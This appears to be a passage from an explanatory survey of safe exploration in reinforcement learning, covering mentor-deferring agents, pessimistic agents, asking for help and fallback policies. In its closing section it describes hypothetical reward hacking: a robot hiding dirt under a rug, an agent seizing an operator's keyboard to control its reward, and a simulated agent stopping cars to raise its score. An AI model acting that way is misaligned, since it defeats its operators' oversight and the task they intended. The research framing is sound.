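An agent can also aim to do as well as a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.

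They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. However, only its exploration is safe, so it may still enter a trap that it mistakes for a good choice.

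Kosoy's agent also checks the actions it chooses for itself, using a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and its advisor. It assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. It takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise it lets the advisor choose. The advisor must have at least a small fixed chance of taking the best action in every state, but needn't be an expert. If the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, Kosoy's bound on its average loss falls by a factor of 10, while the number of times it defers to the advisor grows only about tenfold.

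A mentor can reveal only the results of actions the mentor takes. If the cleaning robot's mentor always takes the long route, Mentee can match the mentor without ever learning that the door opens. Kosoy's condition excludes this case because it requires the advisor to use the door at least sometimes when it is the best route.

### How pessimism preserves a false belief

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with a deliberately pessimistic agent. The agent adds world models to a set, starting with the most probable under its posterior, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest. It defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or if the mentor would do sufficiently better under a model sampled at random from the posterior.

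Suppose nobody has ever opened a valve in the robot's building. One of the robot's models matches the true environment until someone opens the valve, after which all rewards are zero forever. As with the hell in a dogmatic prior, no observation can lower this model's probability relative to the truth while the valve stays shut. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the robot considers, and the worst case for opening the valve is zero reward from then on. The robot therefore won't open it, and this caution prevents it from learning whether opening the valve is harmless.

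Cohen and Hutter turn this into a safety guarantee. If w is the prior probability of the disaster model, the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w.

With w = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, the bound is 1%. With β = 0.95, it is 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, so the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can help, because this raises the probabilities of the true model and the disaster model together.

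The agent's caution protects against disasters that its designers haven't thought of or can't define, as long as the mentor doesn't cause them. But it also blocks new actions that would be harmless or useful. The mentor can correct a false prediction of disaster by opening the valve once, because any later reward above zero rules out the model that predicted it.

The agent can still outperform its mentor by using familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But the guarantee holds only if the true environment is in the model class, and the agent's calculations are feasible only for very simple classes.

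### A guarantee for an agent that asks for help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance in an environment with traps, infinitely many states and no resets, while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps. Their measure compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor would avoid, every later step counts as a loss, whereas asymptotic optimality does not penalize such a mistake.

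In each state, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. It then finds the most similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks for help and copies the mentor's answer. Otherwise it follows its prediction. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

The method assumes *local generalization*. When the agent copies an action the mentor took in a different state, the resulting probabilities differ from those under the mentor's correct action for the current state by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. A wrong prediction in a familiar state can therefore do only a little damage.

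Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes the state, L is 1, and the agent acts for 100 million steps. Leaving out other constants and logarithmic factors, the proof gives these figures:

- ε is 0.0001.
- The agent asks for help about a million times, or in 1% of steps.
- It makes about 100 wrong predictions, each of which adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of 1%.

In a longer run, the agent makes more mistakes, but ε shrinks fast enough for the total added risk to fall towards zero. The results are much weaker when the state has more dimensions. With ten dimensions, by the same calculation, the agent asks in 43% of steps, and the bound on the added risk is also 43%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of distance between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

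### Exploring without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has nobody to ask for help. In each round, it either follows a ready-made policy or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no information. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit, but the reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

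Their agent always abstains beyond a certain distance from the familiar. This limit is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 14 for a million rounds. Within the limit, the agent follows the policy until the data show that doing so is harmful. If the policy would also work well beyond the limit, the agent never learns this. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from the familiar, no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that shrinks to zero. The policy might give a reward of 1 everywhere or be disastrous at that distance, and the agent can't find out which without risking the disaster.

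An agent can gradually expand the area it explores if it can measure safety as it goes. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from a set of states the designers know to be safe and assumes a maximum rate at which safety can change with distance. Suppose the safety score must stay above 1 and can change by at most 2 per metre. If the agent is confident that the score at one spot is at least 3.2, it can treat everything within a metre as safe, and measurements taken in that area may let it go further. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state.

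This method can correct an agent that wrongly treats places near the boundary as dangerous, but it can't reveal a safe area on the far side of a dangerous strip. If the score can actually change by 5 per metre, the guarantee fails, and the agent may discover this only by having an accident. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves that, for its own method, the safe zone grows and the model improves until the two reach an equilibrium. The agent may still be uncertain about what lies outside the zone.

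*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an agent explore as long as it can still switch to a cautious fallback policy without exceeding its safety budget. Before each exploratory action, the agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the fallback. If the budget is 10 and the harm so far is 6, the agent may explore when the estimate is 3, but switches to the fallback when the estimate is 5. With high probability, the expected harm stays within the budget in every episode of training.

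The guarantee depends on a safe fallback, a measure of harm, resets between episodes and a model with accurate uncertainty estimates. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that earlier work on learning without help similarly relied on a policy known to be safe, periodic resets and observable safety costs.

### Simulators and other people's data

Designers can obtain the fallback policy from a simulator or from existing data. An agent can fall into traps in a simulator without doing harm, but it learns only what the simulator's builders put in. If they wrongly modelled the robot's door as locked, every simulated push would fail and the robot would become more certain of its mistake. Wendl and colleagues assume a known limit on how far their simulator's predictions can be from reality. The agent can refine its model with real data, but its initial safety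 depends on that limit. Kosoy doubts that simulators can capture everything that matters in tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft.

Data from others can show the results of actions that an agent has never taken. LendingClub could learn about applicants below its minimum credit score from a more lenient lender's records, provided that the two lenders' applicants were comparable. If every lender used the same minimum, their combined records would also lack results for applicants below it. An agent that stays close to others' data also avoids any actions that the original decision-makers wrongly feared.

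### Can these substitutes expose a wrong objective?

A mentor can prevent the harm from a wrong objective without correcting the objective. If the mentor never hides dirt under the rug, Kosoy's agent won't either, as long as the agent is sure enough that the mentor never does. But Kosoy's theorem takes the reward function as given, so the agent never checks whether the dirt sensor is a good basis for reward. *New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that under certain assumptions, delegation also keeps the agent from tampering with its reward or with the advice it receives.

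To correct its objective, the agent has to treat the mentor's choices as evidence of what the objective should be. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor knows the reward, and the agent learns it by delegating. This requires a better advisor, one whose most likely action is always the best one, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. The agent can't confirm from the advisor's choices that this condition holds, just as it can't learn from people's behaviour alone how that behaviour relates to their wishes.

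Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem because their agent never sees a reward. It learns only from the mentor's actions, and the bound on its loss holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including the one the designers intend. A faulty sensor therefore can't mislead it. But if the mentor pursues the wrong goal, the agent will too.

For some errors in the objective, the experiment that would reveal them is itself harmful. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent that receives its reward as a number that an operator types. The agent may be unsure whether its reward is the operator's satisfaction or whatever number is entered, no matter who enters it. A Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out, and would keep control of it if its reward rose. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the keyboard alone, because taking it over would have a low value if the reward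 is the operator's satisfaction. They offer this only as an informal argument.

Safety limits protect only against the harms that designers measure. Wendl and colleagues argue that separating reward from safety costs prevents an agent from earning reward through harmful behaviour. This works if the cost function includes the harm, but a cleaning robot whose cost function counts only collisions could still earn reward by hiding dirt under the rug.

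Simulation can show designers that an agent's objective is wrong before anyone gets hurt, as it did when Pan and colleagues' agent stopped cars on a simulated highway ramp. The agent learned only that stopping the cars raised its score.
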